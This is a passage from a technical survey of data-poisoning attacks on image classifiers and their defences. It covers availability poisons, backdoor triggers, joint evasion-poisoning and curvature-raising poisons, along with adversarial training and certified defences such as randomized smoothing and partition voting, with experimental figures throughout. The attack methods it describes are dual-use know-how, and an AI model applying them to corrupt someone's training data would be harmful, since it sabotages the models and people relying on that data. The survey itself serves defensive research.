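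| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.52% | not tested |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, so the damage depends on the direction of the changes as well as their size. The poisons also worked on other network designs. At 8/255, the first version reduced the accuracy of five networks on CIFAR-10 to between 6% and 11%. The best earlier method that Fowl and colleagues tested reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.85%.

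On ImageNet, the class-targeted attack worked far better than the ordinary one. The team's explanation is that, with 1,000 classes to choose from, the ordinary attack pushes most images towards a few of them. The added patterns then predict an image's label only weakly, and the victim model need not rely on them. The class-targeted attack gives each class its own wrong class, so its patterns do predict the label.

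ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its altered training images correctly, so the victim's failure was not due to difficulty learning them. It classified only 6.16% of the clean versions of the same images correctly. Because the clean images differed from the altered ones by at most 8 levels per pixel value, they acted as adversarial examples for this network.

The errors followed the pattern Nakkiran had predicted. If the poisoner had altered dogs towards "cat", the victim model classified normal cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues then relabelled each altered image with the class f* assigned to it, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. Accuracy on normal images rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when they used f*'s probabilities as labels, and to 78.98% when they used only its most probable class.

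This recovery might also have happened because labels from f* carry information about f* itself, which could let a new network copy its decisions from almost any pictures. To check, the team had f* label photographs of house numbers, which are unrelated to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A ResNet-18 trained on those photographs and labels reached only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Copying therefore explains some of the recovery, but most of it seems to depend on what is in the altered images.

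In another test they removed every picture of a cat from the relabelled set, so the only images labelled "cat" were pictures of another class that the poisoner had altered towards "cat". The trained network could still recognise normal cats.

Fowl and colleagues also made poisons with an adversarially trained model f*, which relies much less on non-robust features. These poisons were weak and left the victim model with 81.79% accuracy. This is probably the best evidence for a shared mechanism, because the budget and method stayed the same and only the features available to the attack changed.

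A more thorough search for the perturbations also made the poison more effective. The victim kept 76.35% accuracy with the one-step fast gradient sign method, but only 16.53% with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. Nakkiran's figures fit this pattern. He had repeated the mislabelling experiment at 8/255 with ten steps, and his results imply that with correct labels, the poisoned network would be right 40.4% of the time and give the planted wrong answer 23.7% of the time. With only ten steps, the visible content of the pictures still had more influence than the added patterns.

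It may seem odd that training on adversarial examples with correct labels ruins a network here, when adversarial training does the same thing to make networks robust. The difference is that adversarial training computes new changes as the network learns. If the network begins to treat a cat pattern as a sign of "dog", the next attack exploits that mistake, and the network has to unlearn it. The poisoner's changes are fixed before training begins, so the network can safely rely on them until it meets clean pictures. (Adversarial training on the poisoned images also restored much of the lost accuracy.)

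### When only part of the data is poisoned

These results require the poisoner to alter nearly all of the training data. Fowl and colleagues also trained models on a mix of clean and poisoned images and compared them with models trained on the clean images alone.

| Clean share of the data | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poisoned rest | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poisoned rest |
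|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.25% to 85.34% when 10% of the training data was clean. The poisoned images were nearly useless for training on their own, but they did little harm when the network also trained on clean ones. Clean images of cats labelled "cat" presumably stop the network from treating cat patterns as a reliable sign of "dog".

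An outsider who adds a few hundred pictures to somebody else's dataset would therefore achieve almost nothing with this attack. It suits someone who controls the data at its source. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company could alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that people who scrape the site can't train on them. The attack also requires a network already trained on clean data, which such a company could provide. Gradient matching, by contrast, needs to poison only 1% of CIFAR-10 or less, but it aims to change the answer for a single image.

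### Altering the model and the input together

An attacker with access to both the model and its later inputs can divide the work between them. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote this as a joint problem, where t is the label the attacker wants:

choose parameters θ and input x to minimise L(f_θ(x), t), with limits on how far x may move from the original and on how much θ may change the model's answers to other inputs

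The joint problem, in which an attacker can change both the input x and the model's parameters θ, reduces to evasion if θ is fixed and to targeted poisoning if x is fixed. Altering the input risks making it look wrong, while altering the model risks errors on other inputs that someone may notice. Pang's team solved the joint problem by alternating between a step of projected gradient descent on the input and retraining the model on its normal data mixed with copies of the altered input, usually for fewer than 20 rounds.

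When the two attacks were combined, accepting slightly more of one attack's drawbacks greatly reduced the other's. On traffic signs, altering the input by 5% of what evasion alone would need cut the side effects of poisoning by nearly half. On photographs of skin lesions, the team limited the change to the input and the side effects of poisoning to a fifth of what each attack would have needed alone. Under these limits, evasion by itself produced the wrong label with a confidence of about 0.25 and poisoning by itself with about 0.4, while the joint attack reached more than 0.8.

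Pang and colleagues explain this with geometry. An evader moves the input across the boundary between two classes, while a poisoner moves the boundary past the input. This creates a bulge in the boundary that also takes in other possible inputs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the bulge's volume shrinks much faster than its height, so if the input is moved slightly towards the boundary, the bulge needed to reach it takes in far fewer other inputs.

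The joint attack also worked against a defence meant for evasion. After the team applied adversarial training to the poisoned skin-lesion models, ordinary evasion succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with an input change one thirtieth as large. Its threat model is quite different from Fowl's because the attacker supplies the trained model and is not limited to altering pictures. Pang and colleagues treat a backdoor as the case where one change, the trigger, has to work on every input.

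### Which poisons the explanation covers

The work of Ilyas and Fowl supports the claim that ordinary training makes networks rely on patterns that a small change can reverse, and that both attacks exploit this. An evader reverses the patterns in a test image, and a poisoner can use the same changes during training to make the network associate those patterns with the wrong label. The relabelling test, the matching confusions and the weakness of poisons made with a robust network all fit this account, and random noise does not reproduce the effect.

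Some earlier clean-label attacks, such as Shafahi's poisoned frogs and Turner's backdoors, probably depend on the same patterns, because they also used adversarial changes. This is an inference, since this work did not include relabelling or robust-network tests of those attacks.

Other poisons don't need fragile patterns. Gu's team used false labels and an obvious sticker, and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes changed word counts. Hidden changes to whole datasets can also work in more than one way. "Unlearnable examples", the method that left Fowl's victim model with 19.85% accuracy, lower the loss on each training picture instead of raising it.

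## 2020 to 2026: adversarial training as a defence against poisoned data

Some poisons work by making a network rely on fragile patterns, and adversarial training reduces that reliance. A developer who uses it against evasion might therefore be protected from poisoning too. Fowl's team had already found that it restored much of the accuracy their poisons destroyed. Other researchers then tested it against each kind of poisoning, and the results varied by kind. For backdoors, early results contradicted each other.

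### Why it works against availability attacks

Suppose a poisoner moves every training image by at most ε and leaves its label alone. The original image is then also within ε of the poisoned one, because distance is the same in both directions. Adversarial training on the poisoned image lowers the highest loss anywhere within ε of it, and the loss on the original can't exceed that maximum. Averaging over all the images gives

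R_nat(f) on clean data ≤ R_adv(f) on poisoned data

Tao and colleagues proved this in 2021 for every classifier. With a budget of 8/255, for example, a poisoner might raise a pixel from 120 to 128. The trainer's simulated attack can then set that pixel anywhere from 120 to 136, which includes the original value.

The bound holds however the poisoner chose the changes, so knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker to break it. But the bound may be too high to be useful. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network got about half of its test images wrong under attack at 8/255. If a network did equally badly on poisoned images, the theorem would guarantee only that it gets about half of clean images right. The trainer's budget must also be at least as large as the poisoner's, and the trainer may not know how large that is.

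Tao's team used an artificial task to show what adversarial training changes. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Each input has one strong feature, whose average value is y, and d weak features, whose average value is ηy. Every feature also has random noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x, and the probability that it is right is

Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖) ), where μ = (1, η, …, η)

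Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 weak features, a single weak feature gives the right answer 50.4% of the time, but all of them together give it 84% of the time, as often as the strong feature does.

The poisoner may change each feature by 0.02, a fiftieth of the noise. Shifting every weak feature by that much against the label turns its average from 0.01y into −0.01y. The results on clean data are:

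| Training | Weights learned | w·μ | ‖w‖ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on clean data | 1 for the strong feature, 0.01 for each weak one | 2 | √2 | 92% |
| Ordinary, on poisoned data | 1 for the strong feature, −0.01 for each weak one | 0 | √2 | 50% |
| Adversarial, on poisoned data | The strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 84% |

Adversarial training drops the weak features because a simulated attacker who can shift each one by 0.02 can always reverse its average of 0.01. Accuracy stays below 92% because the weak features contained real information. With 40,000 weak features, ordinary training would reach 99% on clean data and 9% on poisoned data, while the strong feature alone would still give 84%.

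A poisoner can also shift the weak features towards the label, so that their average becomes 0.03y. Ordinary training then gives them too much weight, and accuracy falls slightly, to 90%. Adversarial training discounts each one by 0.02, which leaves almost exactly the right weights and restores accuracy to 92%.

Tao's team tested six poisons on a ResNet-18 using CIFAR-10, each with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Some changed each image differently, and others applied the same change to every image in a class. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

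| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Feng's noise generator | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Each image altered towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Each image altered towards its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One change per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
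| One change per class, towards its own class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

The strongest poison reduced accuracy to 9.40%, and adversarial training restored it to 86.37%, slightly more than it achieved on clean data. Adversarial training lowers accuracy compared with ordinary training, here by about 9 points, even when nobody has poisoned the data.

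The random patterns are surprising because they contain nothing taken from real images. The network learns each pattern as a sign of its class. The patterns took about six seconds to compute, compared with five days for Feng's method, and did more damage. Adversarial training stopped them too, as would be suggested by the theorem, which covers any small change, not only those that exploit natural features.

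In practice the trainer can often use a smaller budget than the theorem requires. Against poisons with an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for changes shared by all images in a class and 0.25 for changes made separately for each image. A budget of about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the harm from random patterns.

The type of change matters more, because adversarial training stops a network from relying on a misleading pattern only if the simulated attacker is allowed to erase that pattern. Tao's team used a dataset in which each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half reveals the label. An ordinary VGG-16 network scored 99.9%, but it relied only on the digit and did no better than guessing when the digits were random. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel had not fixed this. Tao's team instead let the simulated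 attacker change the digit completely but not alter the photograph. The network then scored 91.3%, and 91.2% with random digits.

### Training against simulated targeted poisons

The theorem offers little protection against targeted poisoning, because it limits the average loss, which a mistake on one picture hardly affects. Adversarial training can still help, but with a large loss of accuracy. One test used the Bullseye Polytope attack, which surrounds the target's features with those of poisoned images. The victim retrained the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10, and the poisoner altered 1% of the images by up to 16/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 cut the attack's success from 100% to 5%, but it also cut accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8%. Training at 16/255 reduced accuracy to 59.0%.

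These figures come from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, who proposed training against simulated poisoning instead of simulated evasion. For each batch of training images, their method does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into "poisons", about three quarters of the images, and "targets".
2. Pick a false label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
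3. Alter the poisons slightly, using five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the network towards the false label.
4. Train on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets together, all with their correct labels.

The defender doesn't know which image a real attacker has chosen, so the method repeatedly simulates attacks on random ones. Gradient matching depends on the network's current parameters, which the defender knows exactly but the attacker has to guess from a substitute network. The defender therefore needs only five steps, while the original attack used 250.

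To make the test harder, the team let attackers retrain their substitute networks with the same defence. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Defence that practised on the same attack | Defence that practised on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
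| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an already trained network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |

A defence trained only against gradient matching still held every other attack in the table to a success rate of 10% or less, which is encouraging because a defender can't know which attack to expect. But twenty trials is a small sample. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all twenty about 5% of the time.

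In the last-layer test against Bullseye Polytope, accuracy was 88.6%, about 3 points below the undefended network and 11 above ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 8. Simulated poisons had to make up more than half of each batch, since at half the attack still succeeded 70% of the time. Two filters did better in this test, stopping every attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but the team had given them the exact number of poisons. Poisons in this kind of attack also cluster around the target, which makes them easy to find. The filters gave much weaker protection against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch.

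Geiping and colleagues also looked at where the poisoned images lay in the network's feature space. When a poisoned image had features close to the target's, the defended network put it in the target's class, as if it were a mislabelled image, and still classified the target correctly.

### Why adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training made a simple backdoor much more effective. They put a small sticker in the corner of training images from one class and left the labels correct. They measured how often the sticker made the network assign test images from other classes to that class.

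| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 18.4% |

The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on the first two datasets. A single altered pixel worked 69.8% of the time on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 31.1% on an ordinary one. When Weng's team poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images with the full sticker, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. A training method that gives proofs of robustness had a similar effect.

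Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network depend on features that small changes can't reverse, such as a bold sticker. Turner's team had needed to make adversarial changes to the rest of the picture before networks would reliably learn a trigger in correctly labelled images. Here the victim's own training probably has much of the same effect, because it makes fine textures unreliable in every image and leaves the sticker intact.

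The meta-review from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, recommended a narrower reading. It said that robust models use different features from other models, so they more readily pick up triggers that match the image's class. This fits the evidence better than a general conflict between two kinds of robustness. When the poisoner also falsifies the labels, Weng's team found that the attack succeeded against ordinary networks 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, so adversarial training could hardly make the problem worse.

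In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved that adversarial training can defeat backdoors under certain conditions. Their attacker adds a trigger to pictures of one class and labels them as another. None of the possible triggers changes what the picture shows. The trainer knows every trigger the attacker might use and trains against the worst of them.

Suppose some training images of dogs have a coloured square and the label "cat". Adversarial training requires the classifier to label clean dog images "dog" even after the simulated attacker adds the square, but fitting the poisoned data requires it to label dogs with the same square "cat". With enough data, it can't do both. Either the training loss stays high, which reveals the tampering, or the trainer gets a classifier that resists the backdoor. In a trial on MNIST, the worst-case training loss rose with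 the share of poisoned images.

The proof assumes that the trainer can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss, which may take an impractical amount of computation. Manoj and Blum left open how far the result extends to deep networks. The result is consistent with Weng's experiments, because Weng's simulated attacker could change pixels by only a few levels and so couldn't add or remove the sticker.

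They also proved that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible only if the model has spare capacity, meaning it can give arbitrary labels to some unnatural inputs without changing its answers on natural ones. For example, handwritten digits rarely reach the corners of the image, so a classifier can give any label to images with a bright corner and still classify normal digits correctly.

### Matching the training to the trigger

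*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of adversarial training that differed in how the simulated attacker could alter an image. In the usual version the attacker changed the brightness of pixels, and in the spatial version it moved pixels slightly. The team tested both on CIFAR-10 against two backdoor triggers, a small checkerboard patch and a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into the whole image.

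| Trigger | Changes used in training | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | None | 100% |
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | Brightness, up to 12/255 | 100% |
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | Brightness, up to 16/255 | Close to 0% |
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | Spatial | 3% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | None | 98% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | Brightness, up to 4/255 | 5% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | Spatial | About 80% |

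Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels breaks up a small patch, so the network can't learn to depend on it. Small changes in brightness leave a bold patch readable. Brightness changes presumably work better against the blended picture, since they can cancel a faint pattern, while small movements leave most of it in place.

The size of the training budget also explains part of the disagreement. Against the patch, brightness training made the backdoor stronger as the budget grew to 12/255, a range that includes the 8/255 Weng's team used. At 16/255 the backdoor disappeared, but the network's accuracy fell to about 70%. Spatial training gave the same protection with accuracy of about 84%. Random pixel movements were a poor substitute, leaving the backdoor working 45% of the time at similar accuracy.

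Trigger size also matters. On adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the success of Weng's sticker fell from 65.4% at 21 by 21 pixels to 49.6% at 14 by 14 and 18.2% at 7 by 7. So brightness training helps large, bold triggers most and can weaken faint ones spread over the image. One exception is the watermark Weng's team tried on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the trigger's success from 84.2% to 90.9%. Their watermarked images had correct labels while Gao's blended ones had false labels, and the two triggers may also have differed in strength.

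Even among small patches, a defender needs to train on something like the real trigger. Geiping's team adapted their simulated-poison method to defend against attacks that placed a 4-by-4-pixel patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, in 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Training with patches of random noise cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 30% for the checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% for the logo. Training with patches taken from other training images worked against both, lowering the success rate to about 26% and leaving accuracy above 91%. Searching for the worst possible patch took about six hours and helped little, probably because the search seldom finds it.

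A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Gao's team combined brightness changes of up to 2/255 with spatial changes. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell from 97.9% to 5.5% and accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2%. Another defence, which repairs the network after training, kept accuracy at 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and left the average success rate at 7.8%, but it needs clean images.

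The team also used gradient matching to design poisons specifically against adversarial training, but these succeeded less than 3% of the time. They thought the optimisation problem was too hard for their method to solve, so this failure is weak evidence that the defence is secure. Their attack also kept the trigger fixed, whereas a determined attacker could look for one that survives both brightness and spatial changes.

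### Backdoors after training

Adversarial examples can also help to remove a backdoor from a trained network. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran evasion attacks on CIFAR-10 networks without aiming for a particular wrong label. The errors were spread about evenly over the classes on a clean network, but on a backdoored network most of the altered images were classified as the backdoor's target class. These images' features inside the network also resembled those of images with the trigger.

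The defender can therefore use these adversarial examples in place of triggered images. Further training on them with their correct labels teaches the network that the trigger's features can occur in any class, which breaks the link to the attacker's label. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. As the backdoor fades, the same procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training.

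Weng's team had seen something similar with a defence that reconstructs likely triggers and then trains the network to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, a complex watermark still succeeded 39.3% of the time after this defence in an ordinary network, but only 1.2% of the time in an adversarially trained one. Filters applied before training worked better for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, two of them caught every poisoned image for that network but only about half for the adversarially trained one. In both comparisons, the poisoned images had false labels for the ordinary network and correct labels for the adversarially trained one, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

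Later summaries still disagree in emphasis. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a general finding that robustness to some evasion attacks can make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, reaches a more favourable result for poisons with false labels, using a close relative of adversarial training. For a small ℓ2 budget, the worst-case loss is approximately

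L(f(x), y) + ε × (size of the gradient of L with respect to x)

Adversarial training therefore penalises a network whose loss rises steeply when the input changes. Granziol penalised this steepness directly by adding the square of the loss's gradient with respect to the input to the training loss. In a simplified model of very wide networks, he proved that this penalty weakens a false-label backdoor but always makes the model fit its training data less well. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger penalties lowered both the backdoor's success rate and ordinary accuracy.

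### Poisons that target robustness

All of these tests measured whether a defended network gives correct answers on clean images or ignores a planted error. A developer who uses adversarial training usually also wants robustness to evasion, and a poisoner can attack that robustness instead. Tao, Feng and colleagues called this a stability attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022).

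In their artificial task, the poisoner strengthens the weak features from 0.01y to 0.03y, and adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 discounts them to 0.01y. Accuracy returns to 92%, which looked like a success in the 2021 analysis. But the classifier again uses all 10,000 weak features, as it would after ordinary training on clean data, so an evader who can shift each feature by 0.02 reduces its accuracy to 49%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would keep 84% accuracy under the same attack.

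For real images, the team altered each training image by up to 8/255 so that a slightly robust network became more confident of the correct label. They then trained a new ResNet-18 adversarially on the altered CIFAR-10 images and measured its robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong evasion attacks.

| Training images | Budget for adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Robust accuracy |
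|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Fowl's adversarial poisons | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Altered towards the correct label | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Altered towards the correct label | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The poison raised ordinary accuracy by 6 points while lowering robust accuracy by more than 11. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would think the data was unusually good. Robust accuracy also fell on three other datasets, including a reduced version of ImageNet, where it dropped from 18.54% to 12.53%.

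A larger training budget can prevent this. A poisoned image and an evader's image are each within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. Tao and colleagues used this to prove that a training budget of 2ε is enough, provided that the network can achieve a low adversarial risk at that budget. In practice, a budget of 14/255, slightly less than 2ε, worked best. It restored robust accuracy but removed the gain in ordinary accuracy.

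The poisoning attack assumes that the attacker can alter the whole dataset. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 37.6% when all the images were poisoned, 43.7% when 20% were clean, and 50.6% when either 80% or all were clean. An outsider who can alter only a small part of a dataset would therefore achieve little.

Networks with ordinary training need no poison to fail at 8/255, since their robust accuracy there is already zero. In 2026 He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, described a way to make them fail under much smaller changes. Their attack increases the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the input moves. Near an image that a network has learned well, the slope is almost flat, and a change of size h in a given direction raises the loss by about

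½ × c × h²

where c is the curvature in that direction. If the poisoner makes c four times as large, the evader needs a change only half as big to do the same damage.

The attack repeatedly trains a network on the clean and poisoned images together, then adjusts the poisons to keep their loss low while raising the curvature around them. Calculating the full curvature for one CIFAR-10 image took about 8 seconds, so the team used an approximation that took 0.008 seconds.

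He and colleagues wanted the poisoned network to look normal until someone used it. They succeeded on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 72% with or without the poison. But the poison reduced the smallest change that fooled the network, as measured by one standard attack, from 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%. The poison was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where it cut the accuracy of a VGG-16 network from 89% to 75%. Anyone familiar with that dataset would suspect a problem, but a developer with a private dataset and no clean copy might not know what accuracy to expect.

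The loss of robustness on CIFAR-10 was much larger. With poisons limited to 3/255, the same VGG-16 classified 21% of images correctly under a gradient attack of 1/255, compared with 71% for a clean network. The poisoned network was also more sensitive to random noise in the test images, classifying 45% correctly compared with 80% for the clean one.

Adversarial training only partly repaired the damage. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the poison reduced the smallest change that could fool the network from 1.24% of the image's size to 0.39%, and adversarial training on the poisoned images brought it back up to 0.79%. The defended network was still easier to fool than an ordinary network trained on clean data. He et al. got better protection by penalising curvature directly during training, which raised the figure to 1.54%. However, accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 81% for the clean network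 and 76% for the poisoned one without a defence.

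## 2019 to 2026: proofs of robustness and their limits

Most claims about robustness rest on attacks that failed, so a better attack can overturn them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. Tao and colleagues proved a bound for adversarial training that also holds for every attack, but it limits an average over many inputs, and an attacker may care about only one. Certificates for single predictions need an exact statement of what the attacker may change. Researchers could prove very different limits for evasion and for poisoning.

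### Noise added to the input

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned any classifier f into a new classifier g that comes with a certificate. To classify x, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

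R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof relies on overlap. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly coincide. The answers f gives on the old cloud therefore limit what it can give on the new one. With two classes, the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability of returning the winning class falls to

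Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.3 lowers this from 0.90 to 0.75 in the worst case, and a change of size 0.64 lowers it to 0.50, where the outcome of the vote is no longer certain. Since such an f could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

The theorem holds for any f, however large or irregular. In 2019 this was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, and so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test images, using a classifier that got 67% right without an attack. At a radius of 3, with more noise, they certified 12%, and the classifier got 44% right without an attack.

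These radii are small. A change with an ℓ2 size of 1 can shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each, but a 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and shifting all of them by 8 levels has an ℓ2 size of about 12. The ImageNet certificates therefore don't cover every change that the usual 8/255 budget allows.

### Noise added to the training data

A year later Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the same idea to poisoning. They treated training and prediction as one function, which takes a dataset and a test input and returns a label. The noise can then go into the dataset. In their version, a defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier, and takes the majority answer over all the random flips. If one of two classes gets a share p of this vote, an attacker cannot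 change the result by altering r labels as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

If 99% of the classifiers vote for the same class (p = 0.99) and the defender flips each label with probability q = 0.4, the attacker can change 19 labels without changing the prediction. With the same vote and q = 0.1, the bound is below 1, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to even one changed label. The defender has to flip many labels to mask the attacker's changes, and the classifiers trained on those labels still have to agree with each other.

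Doing this directly would mean training a huge number of classifiers. Rosenfeld's team instead used linear classifiers on features from an existing network, which let them bound the vote mathematically, without sampling. In telling dogs from fish, they certified the correct answer for 81.3% of test images against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. No earlier method had certified individual predictions against any kind of poisoning.

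Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, put Gaussian noise into the training images to certify against backdoors. The formula for R stays the same, but the attacker's changes to all the training images now share it:

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R

If r images contain the same trigger, the guarantee holds only if the trigger's ℓ2 size is below R/√r, where R is the certified radius. For a radius of 0.64 and 100 poisoned images, the limit is 0.064. Changing one grey-scale pixel from black to white has size 1, so an obvious sticker is far over the limit.

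The tests on CIFAR-10 used a trigger of size 0.1 and 1,000 networks, each fine-tuned on a noisy version of about 50 training images. Among triggered test images that had fooled an ordinary network, Weber and colleagues' method classified about 43% correctly and certified the correct answer for about 24%. Their guarantee also doesn't cover false labels. It covers only the effect of the trigger, so the answer will match what training without the trigger would give, but with any labels the attacker changed still in place.

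### Counting examples instead of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, dropped the noise and relied on a vote among networks that share no training data:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example. For images, they added up the pixel values, divided by k and used the remainder.
2. Train one network on each part.
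3. Show the test input to all k networks and return the class with the most votes.

Adding or removing an example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose the winning class has 150 votes and the runner-up 80. An attacker who switches a vote from one to the other cuts the lead by two. After 34 switches the count is 116 to 114, and the result stands. A 35th switch produces a tie at 115, which a fixed rule then settles. For n₁ votes against n₂, the number of changes that cannot alter the result is

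(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. If it used the example's position in a list, adding one new example near the top could move every later example into a different part.

The proof treats a network as compromised if the attacker has changed anything in its part of the training data. Changing one pixel by one level therefore counts the same as replacing the whole image and falsifying its label, so the limit is a number of examples, not pixels, and does not depend on what a labeller would notice. Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The 34 changes in the example thus allow for 34 added images or 17 altered ones.

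| Dataset | Number of parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The CIFAR-10 result is weak. Nine changes amount to four altered images out of 50,000, whereas the gradient-matching attack altered 500. The number of changes the guarantee can cover is at most half the number of parts. Using more parts raises that limit but gives each network fewer training images. With 250 parts, each network saw about 200 images and was right only 35% of the time.

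Certificates can be much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because each network can then learn from all the images without their labels and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 false labels, with an accuracy of 89%.

The low numbers for general poisoning may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. For instance, if a CIFAR-10 picture needs 1,000 examples, the training set of 50,000 could tolerate about 50 poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, voting over separate parts of the training set is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the most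 data-efficient learner.

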